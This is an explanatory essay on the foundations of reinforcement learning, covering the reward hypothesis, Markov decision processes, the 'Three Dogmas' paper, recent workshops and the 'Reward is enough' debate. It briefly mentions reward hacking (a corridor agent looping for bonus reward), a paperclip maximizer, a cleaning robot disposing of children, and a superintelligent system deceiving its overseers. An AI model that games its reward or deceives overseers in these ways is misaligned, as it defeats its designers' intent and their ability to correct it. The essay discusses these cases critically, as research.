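# Rethinking the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning: Goals, Values, Rewards and Formalisms

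## What reinforcement learning assumes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to behave from the consequences of its own actions. Unlike in supervised learning, nobody shows the system the correct action for each situation. It tries something, receives a number, and gradually comes to favor actions that have led to higher numbers. Programs that learn this way have beaten the best human players at backgammon and Go. The mathematics behind them assumes that a goal can be written as a numerical reward, that the world is a Markov decision process, and that learning means finding the best policy. Most researchers in the field take these assumptions for granted, but since 2021 a number of computer scientists and philosophers have questioned them, some with theorems and some with position papers. The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement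 Learning* (2018), presents the view they question.

### A three-step walk

The agent is the system that chooses actions, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step the agent receives the current state, a description of the environment, and picks an action. One step later the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is always a single number.

Suppose the environment is a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, with a goal just past C. The agent starts on A and can step left or right (a step left from A leaves it where it is). Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of 0. A policy specifies the action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. "Always step right" is a policy, and so is "flip a fair coin to choose the direction".

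To score a policy, researchers add up the rewards it earns over time. This sum is the return. Usually they scale down later rewards by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, written γ (gamma):

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the goal earns 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy, where "expected" means the average over everything that chance might do. For the two policies in the corridor it looks like this:

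| Square | Always step right | Flip a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The entries in a column constrain one another. Under "always step right", the value of B is the reward for leaving B, which is 0, plus 0.9 times the value of C. The Bellman equation generalizes this relation by averaging over possible actions and outcomes, and nearly every algorithm in the field uses it in some way.

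Value in this sense is a forecast of reward and is unrelated to values in ethics. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, the philosopher Julia Haas uses a cup of coffee to explain the difference between reward and value. Only drinking the coffee is rewarding, but grinding the beans has high value because it leads to drinking the coffee.

One reason to discount rewards is to keep the return finite. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to infinity without a discount, but to 10 with γ = 0.9. The choice of γ also changes what the agent has reason to do. If γ is 1 in the corridor, the coin-flipper eventually reaches the goal and earns a return of exactly 1, the same as the agent that walks straight there, so the return no longer favors speed. Sutton and Barto present this problem as an exercise in which a robot gets 1 for escaping a maze, with no discount, and doesn't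 improve however long it trains. A common remedy is to give the robot a reward of −1 for every step it spends inside.

The corridor is a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of states, actions, rewards and a function p(s′, r | s, a), the probability of moving to state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. Given the current state and action, earlier events make no difference to what comes next. Sutton and Barto describe this Markov property as a restriction on the state. Suppose, for example, that the goal opens only for an agent that has picked up a key on A. To predict the reward, one must then know both the agent's square and whether it has the key, so the designer of the problem puts the key into the state. In principle, one could always use the whole history of observations and actions as the state. But the history keeps growing and no state ever repeats, so a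 learner that keeps a separate estimate for each state could never benefit from experience.

If the world is an MDP with finitely many states and actions, the idea that learning means finding the best policy follows almost directly. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that every such MDP has at least one optimal policy that needs no randomness and never changes over time. Known methods can compute this policy, and an agent that has found it can stop learning.

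### From Bellman to the reward hypothesis

The parts of this picture came from two traditions that developed mostly separately for decades. In the psychology of animal learning, Edward Thorndike proposed in 1911 that animals tend to repeat responses that led to satisfaction in the same situation. In optimal control, engineers wanted controllers that minimize or maximize some measure of a system's behavior over time. Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming for this problem in the 1950s, solving for values by working back from later states to earlier ones, and he introduced the MDP in 1957. Ronald Howard introduced policy iteration in 1960, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. These methods required complete knowledge of the function p, which a learner seldom has. Sutton and Barto credit Chris Watkins's 1989 work with fully joining dynamic programming to learning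 from experience.

A control engineer starts with a quantity to maximize. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis makes the broader claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" is "well thought of" as maximizing "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The signal is called reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) traces Sutton's statement to 2004. The textbook repeats it and credits the computer scientist Michael Littman with suggesting it.

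The reward hypothesis makes several assumptions. "Expected" means that a coin toss between a return of 1 and a return of 0 is worth the same as a certain 0.5. "Cumulative sum" means that rewards received at different times are added together. "Scalar" means that reward is a single number, so a delivery robot that should be both quick and careful needs an exchange rate between speed and care. A reward can represent a goal only if the goal meets certain consistency conditions, which are closely related to the axioms of utility theory. Since the hypothesis covers "all" goals, it is true only if every goal meets these conditions.

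Sutton and Barto defend the hypothesis mostly by listing things that have worked. To teach a robot to walk, researchers reward forward motion at each step. A can-collecting robot gets 1 per can, and a chess program gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Sutton and Barto grant that rewards might seem a limiting way to state goals, but reply that rewards have proved flexible in practice. This is good evidence that rewards can express very many goals, but rather weak evidence that they can express all of them. Sutton and Barto also allow that the MDP framework may not usefully represent every decision-learning problem, and in one exercise they ask the reader to look for clear exceptions. In day-to-day research, people have seldom treated the hypothesis as something to test. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan compare its role to that of the Church–Turing thesis in computer science, a claim about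 what computation is that people mostly build on and rarely examine.

The reward hypothesis has wider significance when combined with a definition of intelligence. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." Sutton used nearly the same words when asked what AI is in a 2021 conversation published by AIhub. If intelligence is the computational part of achieving goals, and every goal amounts to maximizing expected cumulative reward, then a system that could do this for any reward would fully meet the definition. Bowling and colleagues infer that succeeding at reinforcement learning is sufficient for succeeding at AI. They distinguish this from the reward-is-enough hypothesis of Silver and colleagues, which holds that intelligence and its abilities can be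 understood as serving reward maximization.

The argument is valid, but it proves less than it may seem to. "Solving" reinforcement learning here means doing well at any goal in the world, which is about as hard as achieving intelligence. McCarthy himself did not think his definition settled much. Asked for a solid definition of intelligence that doesn't refer to human intelligence, he answered "Not yet", because nobody could say in general which computational procedures to call intelligent. The argument also doesn't explain where the right reward comes from.

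### Two jobs for one number

In the corridor, the reward of 1 has two roles. It defines the task as reaching the goal, and it is the only feedback the agent can learn from. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes the second role as leaving "bread crumbs" that help the agent find its way to a solution.

A simple learning rule shows the crumbs at work. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the value of each square, and after each step from s to s′ it corrects the estimate:

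V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is a step size, say 0.5. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, which includes the reward just received. If all estimates start at 0, only C changes on the agent's first walk to the goal, rising to 0.5. On the second walk, C rises to 0.75, and B rises to about 0.23 because it leads to C, whose estimate is now above 0. A's estimate first changes on the third walk. After many walks, the estimates for C, B and A settle at 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

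All this depends on the agent reaching the goal. In a corridor of a hundred squares, an agent that starts by choosing left or right by coin flip needs 10,100 steps on average before it receives any reward. To help it, a designer might also reward progress. Suppose that in the short corridor she adds a bonus of 0.25 for every step to the right that does not reach the goal. Walking straight to the goal now earns 0.25 + 0.225 + 0.81 = 1.285, but moving back and forth between A and B forever earns 0.25 / (1 − 0.81), or about 1.316, so an agent that maximizes return will never reach the goal. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Sutton and Barto warn of the same problem in chess, where a program with a bonus for captures might learn to take pieces and lose the game. They advise using the reward to specify what the designer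 wants achieved and putting hints about how to achieve it elsewhere, such as in the agent's initial value estimates.

That advice is sensible, but it has exceptions. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, start from the finding that when an agent has limited abilities, its designer can do better by giving it goals that differ from the designer's own. The designer finds such a reward by training the agent on different candidates and scoring the resulting behavior against the original goals. Sutton and Barto, who also report these experiments, compare this to evolution. Animals cannot measure the nutritional content of most foods, so they evolved to seek certain tastes, which were a decent substitute in their ancestors' environments but are a worse one in some others. An agent may therefore learn much more from a reward that describes the task poorly than from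 one that describes it perfectly.

### The designer and the agent

Reinforcement learning involves two parties, whom Abel, Dabney and colleagues call Alice and Bob. Alice, the designer, has a task in mind and chooses a reward function, the rule that determines the reward for each step. Bob, the agent, receives the rewards and learns. Defining the task and expressing it to Bob are therefore separate problems, and reward addresses only the second. Alice may know every detail of the environment and think of her task in plain English, but Bob can learn only from his interactions with it. Haas similarly describes reward in machine learning as the researcher's means of communicating what the agent should achieve.

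Textbook language tends to blur the distinction between how the formalism scores policies and what happens inside a trained system. Sutton and Barto write that the agent's sole objective is to maximize its total reward. Within the formalism that is true by definition, because policies are compared by their return, but it is not a finding about what a trained system does internally.

Alignment, the effort to get AI systems to do what people intend, can therefore go wrong in two places: when Alice translates her goal into a reward, and when training uses that reward to produce a system that is meant to pursue the goal. People have long known that the first step is difficult. Abel and colleagues quote Littman and co-authors on how hard it is to put a dollar figure on a scuffed wall or a dropped fork, and Sutton and Barto say that designers often just adjust the reward until the behavior looks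 acceptable. More care and better tools might solve that problem, but they won't help with goals that don't fit the formalism at all, if there are any, because no choice of numbers will convey them. Even the right numbers are not enough if reward does not determine what a system ends up pursuing.

The corridor is enough to show the problem with training. An agent that learned "go to the goal" and one that learned "go right" both receive 0.81 on every walk, so no reward Alice gives in that corridor can distinguish them. If the goal were at the left end, the agent that learned "go right" would walk away from it.

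## The calls for papers and the "three dogmas" argument

Most of the people who have called for a review of these assumptions work in reinforcement learning, several of them at Google DeepMind. Their effort began in 2022, when David Abel and Anna Harutyunyan of DeepMind and Mark Ho, then at Princeton, organized a workshop at Brown University during the Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making conference (RLDM). The speakers included the philosopher Sara Aronowitz and the writer Brian Christian, according to *RL as a Model of Agency Workshop at RLDM 2022* (2022), a notice from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

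*Is the RL problem a suitable model of agency?* (2022) called for papers of one to three pages, each about a single question or perspective. Agency here is roughly the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. The suggested topics tied agency to physics and embodiment, to goals and reward maximization, to abstraction and introspection, and to communication and social welfare. The organizers mainly wanted everyone to leave with at least one new question.

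### Finding the Frame

Two years later Abel and six others organized a larger workshop, Finding the Frame, at the first Reinforcement Learning Conference (RLC) in Amherst, Massachusetts. RLC was a natural home for it, since reviewers there put rigorous methodology ahead of perceived importance, according to Sony AI's *Reinforcement Learning Conference 2024* (2024). The call for papers, RLC's *Finding the Frame* (2024), invited reflection on the "philosophy, practice, and formalisms" of the field and suggested six topics. By late May 2026, RLC's *Finding the Frame* (2026) had nine:

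| 2024 | Late May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Proposals beyond the standard problem or paradigm | Same |
| Rethinking "goals, models, values, or rewards" | Rethinking "goals, agents, models, values, or other core aspects" |
| Methods, benchmarks or applications that explore the limits of earlier paradigms | Novel benchmarks or applications that do so; methods have moved to a separate line |
| Reflections on basic building blocks or methods | Same |
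| Issues with benchmarks that narrow the field's view | Detailed analysis that exposes such issues |
| Formulations of the problem that are implicit in solution methods | Formulations or assumptions that are implicit in current approaches |
| | Methods for new paradigms, if a significant portion of the paper is about the paradigm |
| | Philosophy of science in reinforcement learning |
| | Connections with language models and other foundation models |

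Rather late, the organizers added agents to the list of things to rethink and dropped rewards from it. In April 2026, RLC's *Finding the Frame* (2026) still had the 2024 wording on that line. Dropping rewards does not show that they lost interest in reward, since goals are still on the list, "other core aspects" surely covers reward, and the line on language models mentions reward specification. The addition of agents is more telling, because the lack of a theory of the agent is the first complaint in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, and Abel now sits on the workshop's advisory committee. "Values" probably means value functions here, because it originally stood between models and rewards.

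The interest in philosophy of science had already led to its own workshop, RLDM's *Saving the Phenomena of Minds* (2025). Three organizers of the 2024 Finding the Frame workshop helped run it in June 2025. Its subject was whether reinforcement learning explains minds, and which observations should count for or against that explanation. The speakers' *Reading List* included Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* and Paul Feyerabend's *Against Method* alongside Sutton and Barto's textbook.

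The condition on methods papers is useful because a broad invitation to rethink a field also attracts people looking for a place to present a new algorithm.

### What the calls drew

Judging by titles, the 27 papers in the workshop's 2025 list of *Accepted Papers* divide roughly like this:

| What the paper questions | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization, or the whole paradigm | 2 | *Agent-centric learning: from external reward maximization to internal knowledge curation* |
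| The agent: what counts as its action, where it ends, how it forms models | 3 | *Thinking is Another Form of Control* |
| The state: whether it is Markov, what the agent observes and when | 5 | *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* |
| Other parts of the problem's formulation | 3 | *Putting the Spotlight on the Initial State Distribution* |
| Benchmarks, test environments and diagnoses of why learning is hard | 5 | *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* |
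| No basic assumption (ordinary methods papers) | 9 | *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* |

So a third are ordinary methods papers, and that is a conservative count. Four papers in the other rows also seem to propose methods, each built around a conceptual point. He, Mahmood and White, for instance, shift the boundary between agent and environment so that one algorithm can handle different kinds of action. Including those four brings the methods papers to 13, or about half. Only two papers directly address reward maximization or the paradigm. One of them, *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025), is a reply to *Three Dogmas*.

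The organizers seem to have preferred the more conceptual submissions. According to the 2025 *Schedule*, the three papers with lightning talks were about thinking as a form of control, analogy as a way of constructing models, and agents that curate knowledge instead of maximizing external reward. The invited speakers disagreed about how much needs to change. George Konidaris of Brown University argued that a decision process is the right outer frame for a generally intelligent agent. In his view, the agent needs to be able to construct a smaller frame for each task by learning which observations and actions to group together. Clare Lyle of DeepMind asked whether the framework that describes training a dog to sit can also explain humanity's greatest scientific discoveries.

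The other two editions drew a similar mixture. In *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Gureckis (2024) criticized reducing every goal directly to a reward function, which is just the kind of paper the call was meant to attract. Two papers from the 2026 workshop look more like ordinary research. Both concern world models, which are learned models that predict how an environment will behave. Assistive Autonomy's *Reinforcement Learning Conference 2026* (2026) reports that the doctoral student Logan Mondal Bhamidipaty presented a way to learn and repair such models using preferences. In *Reinformed Dreamer*, Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues (2026) presented a world model that trains efficiently with extra guidance.

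A related workshop series at RLC has a more practical purpose, despite its more radical name. The organizers of RLC's *Workshop on Reinforcement Learning Beyond Rewards* (2025) wanted agents to learn useful abstractions from experience without rewards, so they can adapt quickly to new tasks. They also pointed out that reward functions are hard to specify, which has led researchers to use human demonstrations, preferences and implicit feedback instead. These aims are compatible with fully accepting the reward hypothesis. Nearly all of the 37 papers at RLC's *Workshop on Reinforcement Learning Beyond Rewards* (2024) develop or analyze methods, with rare exceptions such as Kory Mathewson's paper on where the reward signal comes from.

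### The philosophers join in

In 2026 philosophers began hosting meetings on reinforcement learning as well as attending them. The philosopher Eleonore Neufeld and the computer scientist Philip Thomas held an invitation-only meeting on May 1 and 2, which they described in UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*. They thought the field had not examined closely enough how to interpret "reward", what normative assumptions optimization brings with it, or how learning algorithms relate to human cognition. They asked for philosophical analysis of existing frameworks and new technical work, so that each discipline would change the other's work.

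The eight talks covered much more than whether rewards can express goals. Paul de Font-Reaulx defended the view that biological reward signals are evidence about value, and Chandra Sripada spoke about the limits of moral responsibility. Thomas asked what designers should do if AI systems turn out to have experiences such as pain or pleasure, and proposed considering the quality of those experiences alongside performance. John Martin described experiments in which agents needed less memory to learn a good policy when they could use traces in their surroundings, such as footprints in snow.

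The second meeting, also by invitation, took place from August 19 to 21 at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, a few days after Finding the Frame met in the same city. RLPH's *Reinforcement Learning and Philosophy Workshop* (2026) describes the meeting's focus as foundational challenges where reinforcement learning and philosophy meet, and lists its themes as philosophy of mind, agency, computation and artificial minds. Google DeepMind and the University of London sponsored it.

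The same people appear repeatedly at these events. Abel co-organized the 2022 and 2024 workshops, advised the 2026 one and spoke at Amherst, and Martin has been similarly involved since 2024. The meetings are good evidence that a group of established researchers takes the foundations seriously, but they give little indication of how many of their colleagues do.

### Three dogmas

The three organizers of the 2022 workshop, Abel and colleagues, made their own case in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, a position paper published at the first RLC, with no new theorem or experiment. They begin with Kuhn's distinction between "normal science", in which researchers solve puzzles within an accepted framework, and revolutionary periods, in which they rebuild the framework. Kuhn called the framework a paradigm, and included in it a field's basic values and methods as well as its theories. Abel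 and colleagues say that AI has alternated between these phases several times since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, and that in the last few years its systems have far outpaced the theories of learning and intelligence meant to explain them.

They think reinforcement learning could supply the missing paradigm because it deals with the whole problem of an agent pursuing goals in an uncertain environment. They want the field to become a general science of agents, and argue that it must therefore reconsider its focus on environments, its picture of learning as the search for a solution, and the reward hypothesis.

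The title is a homage to "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", a 1951 essay in which the philosopher W. V. Quine attacked two assumptions that many empiricists shared. The parallel is loose, and Abel and colleagues say that "dogma" sounds more negative than they intend and that Kuhn saw a role for dogma in science. Abel presented the paper to an online journal club in March 2026. According to Hadi's *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, the organizer's account of the session, Abel quoted Quine's remark that the less advanced a science is, the more its terms rest on an unexamined belief that everybody means the same thing by them. Abel's example was "agency", which he compared to "computation" before Alan Turing defined it precisely.

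#### The environment spotlight

Abel and colleagues test the focus on environments by asking for at least one canonical mathematical model of an environment, and then for one of an agent. For the environment, any researcher in the field can name the MDP or a close relative such as the partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives an observation that may not reveal the whole state. For the agent, there is no clear answer. One might suggest Q-learning, a popular algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, but it is only one procedure that an agent might use, whereas the MDP covers a broad family of problems.

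The corridor from the previous section has the same imbalance. The function p describes every square and every step, while the agent appears only as a policy. The notation doesn't specify how much memory the agent has or how much it can compute. Abel and colleagues think this has held the field back. Researchers struggle even to define the difference between "model-based" agents, which plan with a model of their environment, and "model-free" agents, which don't use one. They also struggle to study in general how limited resources affect agents, or where an agent ends and its environment begins. Abel and colleagues want a standard model of the agent and axioms for important kinds of agent, which might eventually lead to general laws of agents, "if they exist".

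The imbalance is real, but the test shows a lack of agreement more than a lack of models. Abel and colleagues mention several recent proposals that agree on many points, and they acknowledge that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 AI textbook defined the whole field as the study of agents. An older idea, Russell and Devika Subramanian's "agent function", also has new users. An MDP doesn't specify how the agent works, which has the advantage of letting researchers compare very different algorithms on the same problem. The MDP became standard because of the results researchers got with it, and a model of the agent will need results too.

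#### Learning as finding a solution

The complaint about learning is that researchers tend to assume it will end. A program learns backgammon or Go by playing a vast number of games, and they expect it to eventually play well enough to stop learning. Abel and colleagues describe this as a search through a space of possible functions, at least one of which is good enough to count as solving the task. Standard benchmarks and convergence proofs encourage the same view. In the corridor example, the agent has nothing left to learn once its value estimates settle.

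They prefer to treat learning as adaptation, in which an agent keeps improving and may never finish. Suppose someone moves the corridor's goal from one end to the other every few days. No fixed rule such as "on this square, go this way" will stay optimal. A defender of MDPs can reply that the designer should add the goal's position to the state, which makes a fixed policy optimal again. That works only if she foresaw the change and the agent can observe the goal's position. Both conditions are hard to meet for a system that must cope with the wider world.

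To show that the idea has precedent in the field, Abel and colleagues quote Sutton and Barto as saying that an agent always tries to increase its reward and need never reach the maximum. They cite the 2018 edition, but Henley Smith, a journal club participant, pointed out that the passage comes from a 2015 draft and is missing from the published book. Abel found this puzzling.

"Adaptation" is the weakest part of the proposal. Abel and colleagues admit they don't yet know how to evaluate agents that never finish learning, or whether standard measures still apply, such as regret, the reward an agent loses by not acting optimally from the start. In his talk Abel offered four possible definitions of adaptation: the presence of a special learning mechanism, a meaningful change in behavior due to experience, a gain in knowledge, and improvement on a task. The last is close to the view he wants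 to replace. Hadi found the critique compelling but objected that it remains unclear what an agent should adapt to, over what timescale, and whether the adaptation is in its behavior or its internal representations. Hamidi and Deacon try to fill the gap with evolution's open-ended search for novelty, and Abel planned a further talk on the subject.

#### The reward hypothesis

Abel and colleagues are much milder about the reward hypothesis. They write that it is "not deserving of the title" of dogma. Sutton stated it openly as a hypothesis, and it has helped researchers produce many of the field's most celebrated results. They worry that people adopt it without noticing its conditions. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward can capture a preference relation only if the preferences satisfy five axioms, so anyone who writes down such a reward has accepted all five.

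One of the axioms, completeness, requires that for every pair of outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. Abel and colleagues doubt that every goal allows such comparisons. The philosopher Ruth Chang has discussed whether abstract values such as happiness and justice can be compared at all, and Abel and colleagues add a more everyday pair, a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. At the journal club, the psychologist Alison Gopnik brought up Bernard Williams's example of the painter Gauguin, whose duty to his family and drive to make art cannot be measured on one scale.

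They advise researchers to learn what the axioms require and to stay open to other ways of stating goals alongside reward maximization, such as constraints, attitudes to risk or logical formulas. They also list some assumptions that they do not address, including the habit of starting agents with no prior knowledge and the usual form of discounting. They leave these out because other researchers have already given them plenty of attention.

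### How much would they give up?

Abel and colleagues say in their abstract that it is time to shed the first two dogmas "entirely" and to take a nuanced approach to the reward hypothesis. The body of the paper is less drastic. There they say that they want to balance the focus on environments, not fully reject it, and that learning can "also" be treated as adaptation. MDPs, tasks with solutions and agents that maximize reward would remain important special cases, but would no longer be treated as the whole subject.

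"Dogma" is thus an odd word for all three. The reward hypothesis is an explicit, testable claim, while the other two are emphases that almost nobody would defend if asked. Abel and colleagues admit that one rarely sees research arguing against the importance of agents. They think the word fits for that reason, because people don't question assumptions they never state. But an emphasis can only be more or less fruitful, not true or false. *Three Dogmas* lists questions that are hard to ask in the current framework, which is a reasonable start, but it has no worked example of a problem that researchers got wrong because of a dogma and would have got right without it.

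Harutyunyan, one of the three, has since taken a more radical position with Dabney and Precup. Their *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (2026) challenges the primacy of reward maximization wherever the Markov property fails. They point out that agents based on deep neural networks construct their own states, which may never become Markov. They argue that such agents also need a drive for "coherence", a complementary coupling between the agent and its environment. To express it, they let the reward be a complex number, with an imaginary part as well as a real one. Complex numbers have no natural order from smaller to larger, so "maximize the reward" no longer has an obvious meaning, and the proposal departs from the scalar signal in Sutton's hypothesis. They present it as a sketch of foundations for a new generation of agents.

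At the journal club, the neuroscientist Michael DeWeese defended the reward framework. He said that brains have a common currency, roughly dopamine, for things as different as walking on a beach and eating an apple. People may sometimes seem to violate the axioms because their limited brains rely on proxies and rescale values, and the framework itself may be fine. Abel replied that it is worth knowing what the reward view commits one to, whether or not one accepts it, and DeWeese agreed.

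DeWeese's objection is strong against the example of the beach and the breakfast. People choose between such things every day, and it would be strange if nothing in the brain allowed them to. The objection is weaker against the case of Gauguin, where a person can choose and still deny that one option was better. It also doesn't address the complaints about agents and learning. And if every violation of an axiom counts as a side effect of limited brains, it is hard to say what behavior would count against the view. DeWeese's claim is also about how animals make decisions, whereas the reward hypothesis covers every goal a designer might want to give a machine, including goals no brain has evolved to pursue.

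## The claim that reward is enough

DeWeese defended the idea that a brain can weigh everything an animal wants on one scale. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), the best-known defense of reward, goes much further. It proposes that intelligence, and the abilities that come with it, can be understood as serving an agent's effort to maximize reward. Its four authors all worked at DeepMind. They included David Silver, who had led the creation of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and Sutton, who stated the reward hypothesis.

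Researchers have often studied each ability as a separate problem, treating perception as labeling objects in images, language as parsing sentences, and social intelligence as finding equilibria in games. Silver and colleagues think a single generic objective could produce most, and perhaps all, of these abilities.

### From hunger to intelligence

The main example is a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To stay fed, it has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, choose where to hide them and remember the hiding places. Bluffing about those places also helps, because other animals steal the nuts. The squirrel has these abilities because it would go hungry without them, not because remembering or bluffing is itself rewarded.

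The general argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is a flexible ability to achieve goals, roughly as McCarthy defined it.
2. In an environment as complicated as the natural world, an agent needs many abilities to earn a high return.
3. Behavior that maximizes return must therefore include those abilities, and this holds for a great many different rewards.
4. A good enough learner will find such behavior by trial and error.

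The boldest part is the claim that so many different rewards would be enough. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets 1 for every round pebble it collects. It might start by learning to recognize pebbles and go on to study the tides, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles and found a pebble-collecting corporation. The claim about learning is a conjecture. They don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and they acknowledge that someone could construct environments in which learning fails.

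In a footnote, Silver and colleagues warn readers not to confuse their claim with the reward hypothesis, which concerns what goals are. Either could be true without the other. If no reward can express Gauguin's conflict between family and art, the reward hypothesis is false, but the pebble collector might still become intelligent. If rewards can express every goal but agents develop only the abilities that someone rewards directly, the reward hypothesis is true, but designers would need one reward for grammar, another for memory and so on. Silver and colleagues grant that a designer can always induce a behavior by choosing a reward for it. Their stronger claim is that an agent would learn to talk even if its reward were only about food, because talking helps it to get food.

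The best evidence offered for this claim is AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, whose only reward came at the end of each game and depended on whether it won or lost. Earlier researchers had worked separately on openings, shape, tactics and endgames in Go and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned all of these together and found new opening sequences. The same algorithm learned a different set of skills in chess. So one very sparse reward can produce many coordinated abilities, at least in board games, which have fewer shortcuts to reward than the wider world because the only way to win is to play well.

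In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat called the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless. He complained that Silver and colleagues give no specific evidence and keep repeating that known solutions are consistent with their view. His criticism is unfair to the AlphaZero example but largely right about the wording. One can understand almost any behavior as maximizing some reward if one chooses the reward afterwards. The conjecture about learning is easier to test, since someone could put an agent with a simple reward and no human data into a rich world and see what it learns. Success would strongly confirm the conjecture, but after a failure a defender could always say that the right algorithm is still undiscovered.

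### One number or several

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to the assumption that reward is a single number. They want a vector, which is a list with a separate number for each objective. Silver and colleagues had said that a scalar can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums miss some reasonable compromises. Suppose a delivery robot has three ways of working:

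| Way of working | Speed | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Rush | 10 | 0 |
| Creep | 0 | 10 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 |

If speed has weight w and care has weight 1 − w, rushing scores 10w, creeping scores 10(1 − w) and the compromise scores 4. The better of rushing and creeping always scores at least 5, so the compromise is never the best choice, whatever the weights. Yet an owner who judges each delivery by the lower of its speed and care scores would prefer the compromise.

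This objection holds for weighted sums, but the designer could instead reward the lower of the two scores after each delivery, which is still a single number. Vamplew and colleagues add that some goals, such as giving one objective strict priority over another, can't be expressed as any scalar reward. Such limits count against the reward hypothesis, but the reward-is-enough hypothesis requires only that some scalar rewards lead to intelligence, and rewards based on hunger or pebbles might do so.

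Their argument about particular abilities does address the claim itself. They concede that scalar reward can account for knowledge, learning, imitation and basic language, but not that it can account for generalization to new tasks or the language people use to persuade someone without losing their trust. They argue that an agent that has only received one number has no basis for adapting when that number starts to measure something else. An agent with separate signals for food and water can learn about water while it looks for food, and switch at once when its needs change.

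Separate signals would probably help an agent adapt faster. But an agent with a scalar reward observes much more than its reward, and can learn from those observations to predict where water is. Vamplew and colleagues also say that evolution optimizes for one objective, reproductive fitness, and produced animals with separate drives for hunger, thirst and company. They grant that an artificial agent might develop such drives too, but argue that engineers would do better to build them in. That may be good engineering advice, but in giving it they concede that one objective can be enough.

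They also answer DeWeese's point about a common currency. Food is worth more to a hungry animal, so its exchange rate with other goods keeps changing. This rules out a fixed exchange rate, but a scalar reward can depend on how hungry the animal is.

Their other main objection concerns safety. The pebble collector reminds them of the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They find it troubling that Silver and colleagues call for building general intelligence without discussing this danger or suggesting a suitable reward. This is a serious worry about using the idea, but it doesn't show that the idea is false, since a pebble collector could threaten humanity only if collecting pebbles had made it very intelligent.

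Vamplew and colleagues propose a safer design in which an agent learns policies for many possible trade-offs. People can then review the results and change the trade-off without retraining the agent. Suppose a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, and the agent has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. Ideally, the agent would recognize its uncertainty and ask a person what to do, or shut down. Vamplew and colleagues admit that a superintelligent system might still deceive its overseers.

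### Economic man and behaviorism

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, traces the hypothesis to two theories that he thinks have already failed. One is economic man, the model of people as rational maximizers of wealth. Glukhov points out that people innovate even though the typical innovator can expect little or no profit, and commit crimes even though the typical criminal would earn more from honest work. This shows that people don't simply maximize income, but a reward need not be income. Glukhov anticipates this reply and argues that once the reward includes a sense of calling or fulfillment, nobody can identify what the person is maximizing. This is a good objection to explaining human lives as reward maximization, but it matters less for a machine, because its designer chose the reward and knows what it is.

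The other theory is behaviorism, which explained behavior by an organism's history of reward and punishment. Silver and colleagues had said that their view differs because their agents can construct and use internal states. Glukhov answers that B. F. Skinner, the most famous behaviorist, did not deny inner states and only treated them as secondary. The two views are closely alike, especially on language, which both explain by what speakers gain from it. But resembling a theory that fell out of favor doesn't make a hypothesis false. In the account Glukhov quotes, behaviorism declined because it tried to explain behavior without inner mental activity. Reinforcement learning researchers, by contrast, build agents that predict and plan. Glukhov is right, though, that the explanation is incomplete, since knowing that memory helps a squirrel to eat doesn't tell anyone how its memory works.

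Glukhov also attacks the claim directly. Silver and colleagues had said that a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness must learn abilities such as encouraging children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that it could just as well get rid of the utensils, the pets and the children. So the reward does not determine which abilities the robot will develop, and its designer has to add constraints. But a robot that could do this would still be intelligent, so the example is mostly a warning about how reward is used.

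His remark about plants is more damaging. By biomass, plants are the most successful organisms on Earth. They have no brains, and they live in the same complicated world as squirrels. Silver and colleagues can answer that they count an agent's body as part of its environment, so a plant, which cannot run or climb, has a much less rich environment than a squirrel. But "rich environment" then comes close to meaning "environment in which intelligence is an advantage", and the second step of their argument becomes true almost by definition.

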